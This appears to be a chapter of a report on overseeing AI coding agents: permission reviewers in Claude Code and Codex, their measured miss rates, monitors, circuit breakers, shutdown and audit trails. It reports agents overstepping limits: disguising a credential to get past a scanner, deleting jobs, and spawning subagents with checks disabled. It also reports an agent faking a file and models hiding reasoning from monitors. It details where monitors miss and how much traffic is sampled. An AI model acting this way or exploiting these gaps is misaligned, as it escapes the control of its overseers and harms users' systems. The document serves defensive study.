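In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the project and writes a plan, and normally can't edit the source code until the user accepts it. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of requests for individual permissions.

Anthropic's developer documentation page *permission modes* lists a "keep planning" option that lets the user tell the agent what to change. Many rejections of plans are therefore probably requests for a better plan, and few may have anything to do with safety. The rejections don't show that people are 13 times as vigilant about plans, but they do suggest that people read plans and form opinions about them.

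Plans also address the most common reasons developers intervene. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65% said they intervened when the agent misunderstood the task, 54% when it chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51% when it changed more than they had asked. Only 34% gave a risky or destructive command as a reason. A user can judge the approach and scope of a task from a plan without working out what a shell command does.

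A user may approve a plan to "remove the obsolete test data" without knowing which command the agent will run, or on which database. The agent may also depart from the plan when a step fails. In Claude Code, the first option on a finished plan normally accepts it and starts the work in auto mode, which leaves the review of individual actions to the reviewer model.

Reviewing the finished code can miss harmful actions. For example, a command that sends a password to an outside server may leave no trace in the code. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. The difference wasn't statistically significant.

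Setting permissions in advance by category didn't help people in Yan's study. A third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions when prompted. They approved two-thirds of the overreach they were prompted about. Overall, this group blocked only 40% of overreach, although its members felt about as much in control as the other participants.

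### How auto mode decides

Auto mode uses fixed rules to allow read-only actions and most edits inside the project folder without review. The user's own rules settle some other cases. Most of the remaining actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the reviewer model. Auto mode suspends broad allow-rules, such as one that permits anything in Python, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the review.

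The reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's file of standing instructions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed. It also withholds the results of the tool calls because they may contain instructions that an attacker has planted in a file or web page. A separate filter scans the results before the agent reads them and attaches a warning to anything suspicious.

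Without tool results, the reviewer can't always determine whether the user authorised an action. Suppose a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent looks up the running jobs and cancels number abc123. The reviewer doesn't receive the list of jobs, so it can't check whether abc123 belongs to the user, to a colleague or to nobody. Anthropic accepts this limitation because withholding tool results helps the reviewer resist planted instructions. In its tests, adding the agent's explanations and the tool results also made the reviewer worse at catching overeager actions, in which an agent tries to help but does more than the user authorised.

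The review has two stages. In the first, the model gives a one-word verdict and leans towards blocking. If it blocks, the same model looks at the material again and reasons before it decides. The first stage alone would have stopped 8.5% of ordinary actions, and the second reduced this to 0.4%. But it also released some dangerous actions that the first had caught, which raised the share of overeager actions missed from 6.6% to 17%.

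Auto mode treats anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them. To clear a block, the user has to name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. Permission to force-push, which overwrites a branch's history, must therefore name the branch. A user can also set limits, such as "don't push", but these can be lost during a long session, like any other early instruction, so Anthropic recommends a written deny-rule where a limit must hold.

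When a task is delegated to a subagent, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message inside the subagent, so any task would look authorised. The reviewer therefore checks the task before the subagent starts, while it can still compare the task with the user's actual request. It also reviews the subagent's work at the end.

After a denial, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach without working around the block. After repeated denials, the system involves the user again. If every block ended the run, long tasks would often fail, because even a low false-alarm rate adds up. At 0.4% per action, a run of 100 actions has about a one-in-three chance of at least one wrongful block, assuming that errors are independent.

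### How Auto-review decides

OpenAI's Codex works inside a sandbox that normally limits which folders it can change and blocks network access. When Codex asks to go beyond those limits, or when a connected tool needs approval, Auto-review has a reviewer model decide instead of a person. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes this as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same.

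The reviewer is a separate Codex agent. It receives the exact request and a shortened transcript containing the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and their results. It can also run read-only checks, though it rarely does. The software withholds only the agent's hidden reasoning. Auto-review can therefore look at the list of jobs and see who owns abc123, which auto mode can't do. But text that an attacker plants in a tool result can also reach the reviewer.

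When the reviewer denies an action, it gives the agent its rationale. The agent must not pursue the same outcome by another route, and has to find a materially safer alternative or ask the user. The user can approve the denied action for a single retry, but the reviewer also checks the retry and can refuse again.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate how a reviewer model reduces interruptions with a snapshot of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and denied seven. After four denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after three it stopped and asked the user. Manual approval would have interrupted people 720 times instead of three. The snapshot doesn't show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes, or whether any of the 9,280 unreviewed actions did harm.

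### What the error rates measure

OpenAI reports that Auto-review's recall, the share of dangerous cases it catches, was 90.3% on synthetic cases of overeager behaviour and 99.3% on synthetic cases of planted instructions (prompt injection). The second figure covers only three kinds of attack. It drops to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, although OpenAI considers most of the extra misses too minor to block. On the hard part of the MonitoringBench benchmark, recall was 96.1%, but a run counted as caught if the reviewer rejected any action in it.

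Anthropic's March figures come mostly from real use. Auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 tool calls from the company's employees, and it missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for overeager actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the set excludes any that everyone overlooked. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer model identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to.

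Auto mode's 17% and Auto-review's 9.7% (the complement of 90.3%) don't show that Auto-review is safer, because one set consists of real incidents and the other of generated ones, and nobody has shown that they are equally hard. The false-alarm rates aren't comparable either. OpenAI's reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved, so OpenAI treated the user's approval as the right answer, but those users may have been approving by reflex.

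Independent tests produced far higher miss rates. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AmPermBench, a set of 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up old files, with requests that are deliberately vague about the target, scope or risk. Auto mode let 81% of the unsafe actions through, partly because 37% of the actions that changed something were edits to project files, which never reach the reviewer. Even among the actions it did review, the reviewer let through 70% of the unsafe ones and blocked 32% of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to the different workload and don't consider the two results contradictory.

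In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same benchmark on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and on a third agent, Qwen Code (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026).

| Test | Reviewer | What it had to catch | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | Auto mode | 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
| Anthropic, March | Auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
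| Trębacz and colleagues, April | Auto-review | Synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% |
| Ji and colleagues, April | Auto mode | Unsafe actions on vague requests | 81% |
| Anthropic, August | Auto mode | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Yang and colleagues, November | Auto mode | 24 out-of-scope actions | 54% |
| Yang and colleagues, November | Auto-review | 84 out-of-scope actions | 93% |

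Auto mode's miss rate ranges from 5.7% to 81% depending on the test, so a difference between two products on two different tests means very little. The last two rows share a benchmark, but they can't be ranked either, because each reviewer judged only the actions that its own agent proposed. The results are also noisy. In three rounds of decisions on the same 24 actions, auto mode missed 13, 10 and 16.

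### Requests that leave out the limits

Most of the misses in November occurred because the rule the agent broke appeared neither in the request nor in any earlier tool result. Yang and colleagues recorded 143 out-of-scope actions, and 132 of them broke a rule of this kind. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The benchmark's answer key permits deleting only the user's own files, but the request doesn't include this limit. The agent proposes to delete a colleague's files too, and the reviewer approves.

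The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating which environment, owner and part of the software the task covered, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again. Auto mode's miss rate fell from 67% to 8%, Auto-review's from 92% to 20–26%, and Qwen Code's from 80% to 20%. All three also blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents redid the tasks with the fuller requests, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

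Stronger reviewer models did not make up for a lack of clear limits. In both Codex and Qwen Code, a more capable model missed slightly more actions that it should have blocked. In Claude Code, misses fell from ten to one, but only because the new model refused to answer in the second stage, which the software treats as a block. In another set of tasks, the new model blocked 134 of 224 legitimate actions, compared with 23 for the old one.

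Yang and colleagues tested nine models as reviewers, with and without tool results, under a common procedure. When requests were vague, seeing tool results didn't help overall. When requests stated the limits, it cut the average miss rate from 9% to 2%, and from 60% to 4% for job cancellations. This suggests that Anthropic's auto mode misses appreciably more because it withholds tool results from its reviewer. But the researchers planted no hostile text in what the reviewers read, so they didn't measure how well withholding tool results protects against it.

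Clear limits don't guarantee that a reviewer will enforce them. In one run, Auto-review rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only medium-risk, and approved 16 of them, usually because it judged the effect to be small or reversible. The added sentences came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, but real users will write worse ones. A human approver from another team would face the same problem as the model, since only the person who made the request may know whose files it was meant to cover.

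Sometimes a reviewer doesn't know what a command will do. Caper, a system built by Wu, Chen and colleagues, first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and gives the reviewer a short report of the effects. On tasks where the harm was hidden inside a tool that the command called, 7.8% of runs with Caper ended in harm, compared with at least 35.3% under six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1% of otherwise identical tasks in which the tool was harmless. Reviewers that saw only text tended to block both the dangerous and harmless versions. Caper can undo only local changes, so it disables outside network access, which many real tasks need.

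### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, rating how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Unrequested harm at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the pipeline flags. If it flags more harmless sessions in auto mode, perhaps because a blocked action makes a session more likely to be flagged, auto mode's percentage falls without anyone being safer. Users also chose their own mode, and the two groups may have been doing different work. The comparison is consistent with the tester experiment, but it can't show how much of the difference the reviewer caused.

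Anthropic published another comparison of the two products, for which it commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Nearly all of this gap came from the underlying models, since the rates without a reviewer were 0.09% for the Claude models and 19.03% for OpenAI's. Auto-review stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, but auto mode had almost none to stop.

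Red teams have got harmful actions past both Anthropic's and OpenAI's reviewer models, and neither company claims that its system guarantees safety. Trębacz and colleagues write that Auto-review isn't designed to catch a model that is hiding its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look routine, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check its actions. They recommend other kinds of monitoring for that risk, including of the model's written reasoning.

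## Monitoring running agents and stopping them

A reviewer that judges actions one at a time can approve every step of a run that ends badly. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. While working on a problem that other systems had already solved, the model tried to retrieve their private solutions. A security scanner detected a login credential and blocked the attempt, so the model disguised the credential to get past it. Each step could look acceptable on its own, but together they were a way around a security control, as the model's comments to the user stated.

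After this and similar incidents, OpenAI paused internal access to the model and built a monitor, which is software that follows an agent's behaviour over time. A monitor can assess a whole run, or many runs at once, and can cover actions that need no approval, such as those inside a sandbox. But it often raises an alert only after some of the harm has happened.

### Signals and scores

The software that runs an agent's tool calls can collect most of what a monitor needs, including the calls themselves, the data the agent has read, its spending, its errors and its refused requests. Many models also write out their reasoning, which may reveal a bad plan before the agent carries it out.

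The simplest monitors apply fixed rules to running totals. A support agent that splits one large refund into several small credits would pass a check on each credit, but a monitor can add up the credits and raise an alert when one customer receives more than $500 in a day. Such a rule takes little computing power and is easy to explain, but it only catches behavior that someone anticipated.

A statistical baseline doesn't depend on anyone foreseeing the particular danger. It compares a run with the agent's earlier runs, for example with this score:

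z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is some quantity in the current run, μ is its average over earlier runs, and σ is its standard deviation, which measures how much it varies. Suppose the quarterly-report agent reads 40 customer records on average, with a standard deviation of 10. A run that reads 90 scores 5, which would trigger an alert set at 4. But the year-end report might need 90 records, and an agent that emails the usual 40 to the wrong person scores 0. Agents' varied paths also make σ larger than it would be for conventional software, so a run has to be further from the average to trigger an alert.

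Recognising the wrong recipient takes some understanding of the task, so companies also use language models as monitors. The model receives the transcript of a run and a description of what to look for, and returns a flag or a score. A monitor needs a long transcript to recognise a harmful sequence of actions, but is more likely to miss one in longer transcripts. In an April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes testing a monitor three times on each of 20 hard cases. Its catch rate was 87%, but fell to 63% when 200,000 tokens of harmless transcript came first (tokens are the word fragments that models process). Anthropic runs its monitor many times as a transcript grows, which should reduce the problem.

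*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that reading a model's written reasoning remains one of the best ways to look for bad intentions, though the reasoning can differ from the strategy the model actually follows. Training can make this reasoning less reliable. If developers reward a model for reasoning that passes the monitor, the model may learn to hide its plans instead of dropping them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company accidentally trained on the model's reasoning in a fraction of its training runs, despite its efforts to avoid this. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

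### Who receives an alert, and how fast

An agent that makes a tool call every five seconds makes 120 calls in the ten minutes it might take someone to notice an email. An alert is therefore little use for fast or irreversible actions unless the software also stops the agent. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic built a classifier to detect attempts to escape the test environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call before the call runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

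OpenAI's monitor for long runs pauses the session and alerts the user, who can review what happened and let the agent continue if the alarm was false. Users know the task, so they can often decide in seconds. But they also want the task finished, and people who approve 97% of permission prompts may treat alerts the same way. A security team is more independent, but it has to work out what the agent was supposed to be doing.

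It seems sensible to send alerts about minor oddities to the user, and alerts about anything irreversible or outside the user's own work to someone on call. That person must be able to act on them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends giving reviewers the authority to stop an agent, pause a workflow or revoke access to a tool.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.4% of the harmless ones, which was also auto mode's false-alarm rate on Anthropic's own traffic. Each day the monitor would flag 90 harmful actions and about 4,000 harmless ones, so only about one alert in 45 would be real. At five minutes per alert, reading them all would take about 340 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than 40 people.

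Even a monitor that caught all 100 harmful actions would raise the share of real alerts only from 2.2% to 2.4%. For half of the alerts to be real at 90% recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 0.4% to about 0.009%.

Companies usually reduce the workload by adding a second stage or by checking only a sample. The table is based on the assumptions that the second stage removes 95% of the false alarms and keeps 80% of the real alerts, and that the sample covers 20% of all actions.

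| Arrangement | Real alerts | False alarms | Share real | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor, all actions | 90 | 4,000 | 2.2% | 10 |
| Second stage added | 72 | 200 | 26% | 28 |
| One monitor, 20% sample | 18 | 800 | 2.2% | 82 |

With the second stage, three people could read every alert, but the company would miss almost three times as many harmful actions. Sampling is a poor way to save reviewers' time because it removes real and false alerts in the same proportion, but it lets the company run the monitor on far fewer actions. It works best against repeated behaviour, which the monitor has many chances to catch, unlike a single deletion.

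Ranking alerts by severity helps when reviewers can't read them all. Say the team has time for 100 of the 272 alerts left after the second stage, and seven of the 272 concern irreversible harm. If the team read alerts in random order, it would reach two or three of the seven. A good ranking would put all seven at the top, but if a ranking scores one kind of harm too low, reviewers might never see those alerts.

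The company would also struggle to find out what its monitor misses. In the first arrangement, about 996,000 unflagged actions contain 10 harmful ones, so a random sample of 1,000 would have about a 1% chance of including any. A more practical method is to plant known cases and count how many reach a reviewer and how many the reviewer recognises. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends such tests and a limit on each reviewer's workload. When alerts exceed the limit, the company slows the agents, pauses the less important ones or adds reviewers.

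A rate of 100 harmful actions in a million is plausible. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's published safety findings on Mythos Preview, reports that internal monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single outputs of the model) and unauthorised data transfers in fewer than 0.0002%. At the second rate, a million actions would contain at most two such transfers, and the hypothetical monitor would raise more than 2,000 alerts for each one it caught. The figures count only what the monitoring detected, so the true rates may be higher.

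### How laboratories monitor their own agents

Anthropic's main system for monitoring its internal agents works offline, checking transcripts after the agents have acted. One set of monitors receives only the model's output, including its reasoning, and another also receives the prompt. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the company's document of the same name, lists how much of each kind of traffic the monitors check.

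| Internal traffic | Material checked | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with extended reasoning, from common agent software | Output only | All |
| Outputs with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Impactful tool calls from common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other programmatic traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| All other traffic | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

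A 25% sample covers more than a quarter of agents' activity, because most runs contain many actions and each prompt includes much of what came before. If sampling is independent, the monitor has a 94% chance of checking at least one call in a run with ten impactful calls. At a 0.2% sampling rate, the chance is 2%.

In the April report, the output-only monitor flagged 1.2% of the traffic it checked, and the newer version of the other monitor flagged 1%. A second stage discarded 95% of the other monitor's flags. Another model summarised the rest, and researchers read about 50 runs a week, the same number the commentary gives for August. If the researchers' time stays fixed while agents do more work, the filters have to discard a larger share of the flags.

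Flag rates alone don't show what share of dangerous runs reach a person. Anthropic tested this by adding five transcripts from an internal exercise to a day's traffic, and four reached the researchers. With five cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to nearly 100%. Anthropic also changes the second-stage filters regularly without measuring how the changes affect recall.

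In each of two real incidents, Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster. The first-stage monitor flagged both, but the second stage did not pass either on to the researchers. Anthropic thinks this is probably because the second stage concentrates on the company's most serious risk scenarios, and accepts that this stage should have surfaced these cases too. A company that cares about ordinary accidents as well as sabotage needs a ranking that accounts for both.

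Checking an action before it runs can work better for accidents of this kind. Anthropic reports that auto mode stopped an internal agent from killing processes across about 2,000 pods (small units of computing work). The agent had also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. An offline monitor might have flagged this too, but only after the jobs had been destroyed.

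Anthropic's case for offline monitoring rests partly on repetition. Suppose a misaligned model had n good opportunities to do something harmful and took each one independently with probability p. Even if p happened to be the value that makes exactly one attempt most likely, p = 1/n, the chance of exactly one would be

(1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹

which falls towards 37% as n grows. The chance of either no attempt or several is therefore about 56% with three opportunities, and it rises towards 63% as n grows. If the model makes several attempts, catching an early one gives people a chance to prevent the rest. The argument is sound for independent attempts, but it depends on the monitor catching one of them in time, and it offers no protection if the first attempt does irreversible damage. Anthropic itself limits the claim to threats it can recover from.

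OpenAI tested its new monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the long-running model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. One miss was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine, which did nothing only because it timed out. A different reviewer might have rated the command's severity by what it could have done. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks, though it presumably relies partly on the same monitor to detect circumvention.

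Both companies focused their monitoring on their own internal work, and Anthropic found that it had neglected evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations. It had monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents on its frontier models. It also asks outside testers to give a monitor the permitted scope of each test and to end any run that goes beyond it.

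Flagging more problems doesn't help if reviewers no longer trust the flags. Anthropic also uses automated monitors to look for faults in its training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise. By spring 2026, problems were appearing faster than people could deal with them, and reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives. Faulty environments then stayed in training longer than they should have.

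### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker halts an agent automatically when a count or total crosses a threshold. Claude Code's auto mode returns the agent to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in one session. Codex also stops a run after repeated denials, though Trębacz and colleagues don't give the number. They use the rule partly to discourage the agent from gaming the reviewer, since each new attempt is another chance to find a request that passes.

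Chance alone should rarely trip Claude Code's breaker. If the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of actions independently, it would block all of any given three actions with probability 0.004³, or about one in 16 million. Twenty wrongful blocks would take about 5,000 actions on average. Real errors cluster, though, because an agent that needs a particular file will keep trying to access it, and a reviewer that misjudged the request once may do so again. When the breaker trips, a person therefore has to find out whether the agent keeps attempting something rightly forbidden or the reviewer keeps blocking something legitimate.

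When the reviewer in Claude Code blocks three actions in a row, a person takes over the approvals. In Anthropic's experiment, however, testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands. Someone who has just learned of three blocked actions may pay more attention than those testers did, but nobody seems to have measured this.

A breaker that counts denials also does nothing about harmful actions that the reviewer allows. Companies can set other thresholds for spending, errors, running time or the number of deleted records. The threshold understates the possible loss, because the agent continues to act until the shutdown takes effect:

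loss = threshold + rate × delay

If an agent deletes ten records a second and a shutdown triggered at 50 deletions takes 30 seconds, the agent will have deleted 350 records by the time it stops. For a fast agent, shortening the shutdown delay can matter more than lowering the threshold.

### Shutting an agent down

To shut down an agent, a company has to kill its process, revoke its credentials and cancel any jobs it has handed to other systems. Otherwise, the credentials may still work for anyone who holds a copy, including a subagent, and the jobs will still run. If the deletions in Anthropic's example had entered a scheduler's queue, they could have gone ahead after the agent's process was killed.

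Stopping an agent can also cause damage. Suppose an agent is raising prices by 5% for 1,000 customers and a breaker halts it after 600, leaving the other 400 on the old price. If someone restarts the task from the beginning, the first 600 may get a second increase. The agent's software can reduce this risk by recording each completed change and stopping only between changes. Reversing the 600 changes is part of recovery.

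Pausing an agent is often better than killing it, which can leave a task unfinished. A pause keeps the agent's state intact while someone looks at the problem, so a false alarm causes little more than a delay. Killing the agent and revoking its access makes more sense when it may be leaking data or acting for an attacker, because either would be worse than an unfinished task.

### Failures between agents

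A monitor that follows each agent separately can miss a fault that develops between them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for Australia's industry department, gives an example from AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked a Claude agent to look it up. The Claude agent created an empty file with a suitable name instead of reporting that the list was missing, and the agents then treated the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

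Every search in those four days was reasonable for an agent that believed in the list, so to spot the problem a monitor would have had to connect the search with the file's origin. The Gradient Institute's report suggests recording who created each shared file and on what evidence, and giving overseers a graph of how information moves between agents. It also cites a study in which roughly a third of failures in multi-agent systems came from poor coordination, such as withholding information or failing to ask for it.

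Many of these failures begin when one agent passes free text to another. In the report's hypothetical example, a chatbot asks a booking agent for flights to Sydney but doesn't mention the departure airport. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong city. If the request were a form with a required airport field, the booking agent would stop and ask. Forms also help monitors, because a fixed rule can check a field much more easily than a paragraph.

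Errors can grow as they pass along a chain of agents. The report cites a test of a planner, an executor and a critic in which a flawed initial plan was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. Having more agents vote on an answer helps less than one might expect. In a comparison of more than 350 language models, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

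The same weakness may affect monitoring, since Anthropic uses Claude models to watch other Claude models. Anthropic ran small tests of whether a Claude monitor would overlook bad behaviour by another copy of the same model, and found nothing concerning. But the tests relied largely on automatic grading and on invented scenarios that Anthropic considers unlikely to be very realistic. A monitor from another company might share fewer blind spots, but the error in AI Village spread despite its mixture of models.

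Subagents make shutdown harder too. If someone stops the main agent and nothing passes the signal on, its subagents can continue without supervision. The Gradient Institute's report recommends that shutting down a main agent also shut down every agent it started. As a backup, each subagent can have a time limit, and the platform can cap how many run at once and how much computing power they use.

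These measures work only on agents the company knows about. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a case in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic did not log this employee's AI use or cover it with automated offline monitoring. Old instructions caused the agent to start subagents with permission checks switched off, and one subagent deleted many jobs. People discovered the subagents because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the permission bypass. It believes the subagent meant to delete only its own jobs but can't confirm this because it has no monitoring record of the run.

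## Audit trails

An audit trail is a protected record that lets people determine what an agent did, on whose authority, and whether it followed the rules. Anthropic had no such record for the subagent that deleted jobs on its cluster.

Most agents keep some kind of log, but developers usually write logs for debugging. A patchy log is often enough to find out why a run failed, and developers may prefer one because complete logging slows the agent down. Open Policy Agent, an open-source policy engine, holds its decision logs in memory and drops the oldest entries when space runs out, as Shaw notes in *No Decision Without a Record* (2026). NovaFabric, a recorder built for agents, drops events when it can't reach its collector, so that recording never delays the agent.

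These choices make sense for debugging. But the reader of an audit trail wasn't there when the agent acted, may be in dispute with the company that ran it, and wants to answer a specific question, such as whether a supervisor approved a refund. A dropped entry could contain the answer. Tallam therefore describes audit as producing evidence rather than "logging tagged for compliance".

### Five conditions for an audit

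*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out five conditions that a record must meet before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict. It argues that each can fail while the other four hold.

The first is action recoverability, which means that the record contains the agent's relevant actions in enough detail to reconstruct them. If a log shows that an agent queried a database but omits the query and the data returned, an auditor can check a rule about which agents may use the database but can't find out whose records the agent read. Nian and colleagues therefore measure both the share of relevant actions that appear in the record and the share of necessary fields that are preserved for each action. A log can include every relevant action but almost none of the necessary fields.

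Lifecycle coverage means recording the whole run, including retries, approvals and fallbacks. In one of the paper's examples, an auditor can see that an agent read customer records and sent an email. The log leaves out that a policy check blocked an earlier version, and that the agent rewrote it and got a person's approval on the second attempt. The records of both actions may be complete, but the auditor can't tell whether the agent passed the check the first time or worked around it.

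An audit trail can be used to check compliance with a rule only if it records the fields the rule depends on. For example, a company might forbid agents to contact outside systems after reading personal data. Even a full record of every call will not show whether an agent broke this rule unless the record marks which data were personal.

Assigning responsibility for an action requires a record of the full chain of people and agents behind it. Suppose agent A hands a task to agent B, which uses a third-party skill (a packaged set of instructions and tools) to call an outside service, and the service returns sensitive data. A log of B's call identifies B, but it doesn't show that A started the task or that the software chose the skill during the run.

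The last condition is evidence integrity. A record that contains everything above can still be weak evidence if it sits in an ordinary database table that an administrator can edit without leaving a trace.

The five conditions overlap. When an action is missing, usually some rule can't be checked either, and Nian and colleagues acknowledge that policy checks depend on recoverable actions and on coverage of the run. They also concede that they have no formal proof that five conditions are enough. The list is still useful as a set of questions to ask about a product.

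### One missing field

Nian and colleagues prove that a policy rule is undecidable if a field it needs is missing from every relevant log entry, however many events the log contains. The proof takes only a few lines, because a verdict requires all the fields and pooling the entries doesn't supply the missing one. They call this "not a deep result", but it has a practical consequence. If a company has logged a million tool calls without a label for personal data, logging a million more the same way won't let it check a rule that depends on that label. It would have to add the label to the log's format before the agent runs, because no later analysis can restore a field that nobody captured.

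The result is a little too strong for rules with several parts. If a refund must have a supervisor's approval and stay under $500, a $900 refund breaks the rule even if the log has no field for approvals. Without that field, an auditor can't confirm that the agent complied with such a rule, but can sometimes find that it didn't.

Companies usually make claims about many actions at once, such as "a person approves every external email". Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives such claims three possible verdicts. The claim is contradicted if one violation is proven. It is supported only if there is evidence that the records captured every email the claim covers and that each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor should name the record that would have settled it.

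Zhao works through invented records for a firm whose policy requires a grant for each external email with an attachment. A person must approve the grant in advance, and a separate authorisation server issues it for a specific recipient and the exact attachment. One email has no grant in any surviving record, but the firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. Reporting a violation would be a mistake, because the lost log may have contained a grant. For another email, the server's log is complete and contains no grant, so that email contradicts the firm's claim that it followed the policy. The agent's log shows that someone using a signed-in account clicked to confirm in the chat window, but the agent's own software recorded the click, and it wasn't the approval that the policy required.

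### What to record

The table combines recommendations from Nian and colleagues, Zhao and Shaw with those in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026).

| Part of the record | Fields | Question it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Every entry | Time, sequence number, run identifier, identifier shared with outside systems | In what order did things happen, and which outside records match? |
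| Agent | Identity, version, model, tools and settings in force | Was this the agent that the company approved? |
| Authority | Person who started the task, each delegation, permissions passed on, expiry | On whose behalf did the agent act? |
| Action | Tool, full inputs, result or error | What did the agent do, and did it work? |
| Policy decision | Policy version, result of each rule, final decision | Which rules did the engine apply? |
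| Denied attempts and retries | Refused request, reason, link to the next attempt | Did the agent find a safe alternative or a way around the rule? |
| Approvals | Approver, exact action approved, time, any changes requested | Did the approval cover what the agent then did? |
| Interruptions and gaps | Pauses, shutdowns, start and end of each phase, periods without recording | Does silence mean that nothing happened? |

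Zhao found that the seven minimum audit fields in a draft standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) include the requested action but not the inputs that determine its effect. An auditor with only those fields could learn that an agent had sent an email but not who received it.

A log can record an approval without showing what was approved. Cheng and colleagues show a sample log in which an agent drafts an email, the software asks a person to approve it, and the person asks for a different event date. The log identifies the email by a code and doesn't include the original or the revised draft. To establish what the person approved, an auditor would need the text, or at least a hash of it that could be matched to a saved copy.

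### A hash chain for a refund

A hash chain makes changes to a log detectable. Even a small change to a text gives it a different hash. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it:

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the entry, hᵢ is its hash, and ‖ means joining the two pieces of text. SHA-256 is a standard hash function with a 256-bit output.

A toy hash function makes the mechanism easy to check by hand. It multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the numbers in the entry, and keeps the last three digits. The chain below starts from 200. A supervisor approved a refund of $50, but the agent paid $450.

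| Entry | Content | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer requests a refund on order 815 | 7 × 200 + 815 = 2,215 | 215 |
| 2 | Supervisor 31 approves $50 | 7 × 215 + 31 + 50 = 1,586 | 586 |
| 3 | Agent pays $450 on order 815 | 7 × 586 + 450 + 815 = 5,367 | 367 |

Suppose someone tries to hide the overpayment by changing the approval in entry 2 from $50 to $450. An auditor who recalculates that entry gets 7 × 215 + 31 + 450 = 1,986, so the hash should be 986, but the log contains 586. If the culprit replaces 586 with 986, the hash in entry 3 should then be 167 (the last three digits of 7 × 986 + 450 + 815 = 8,167), but the log contains 367.

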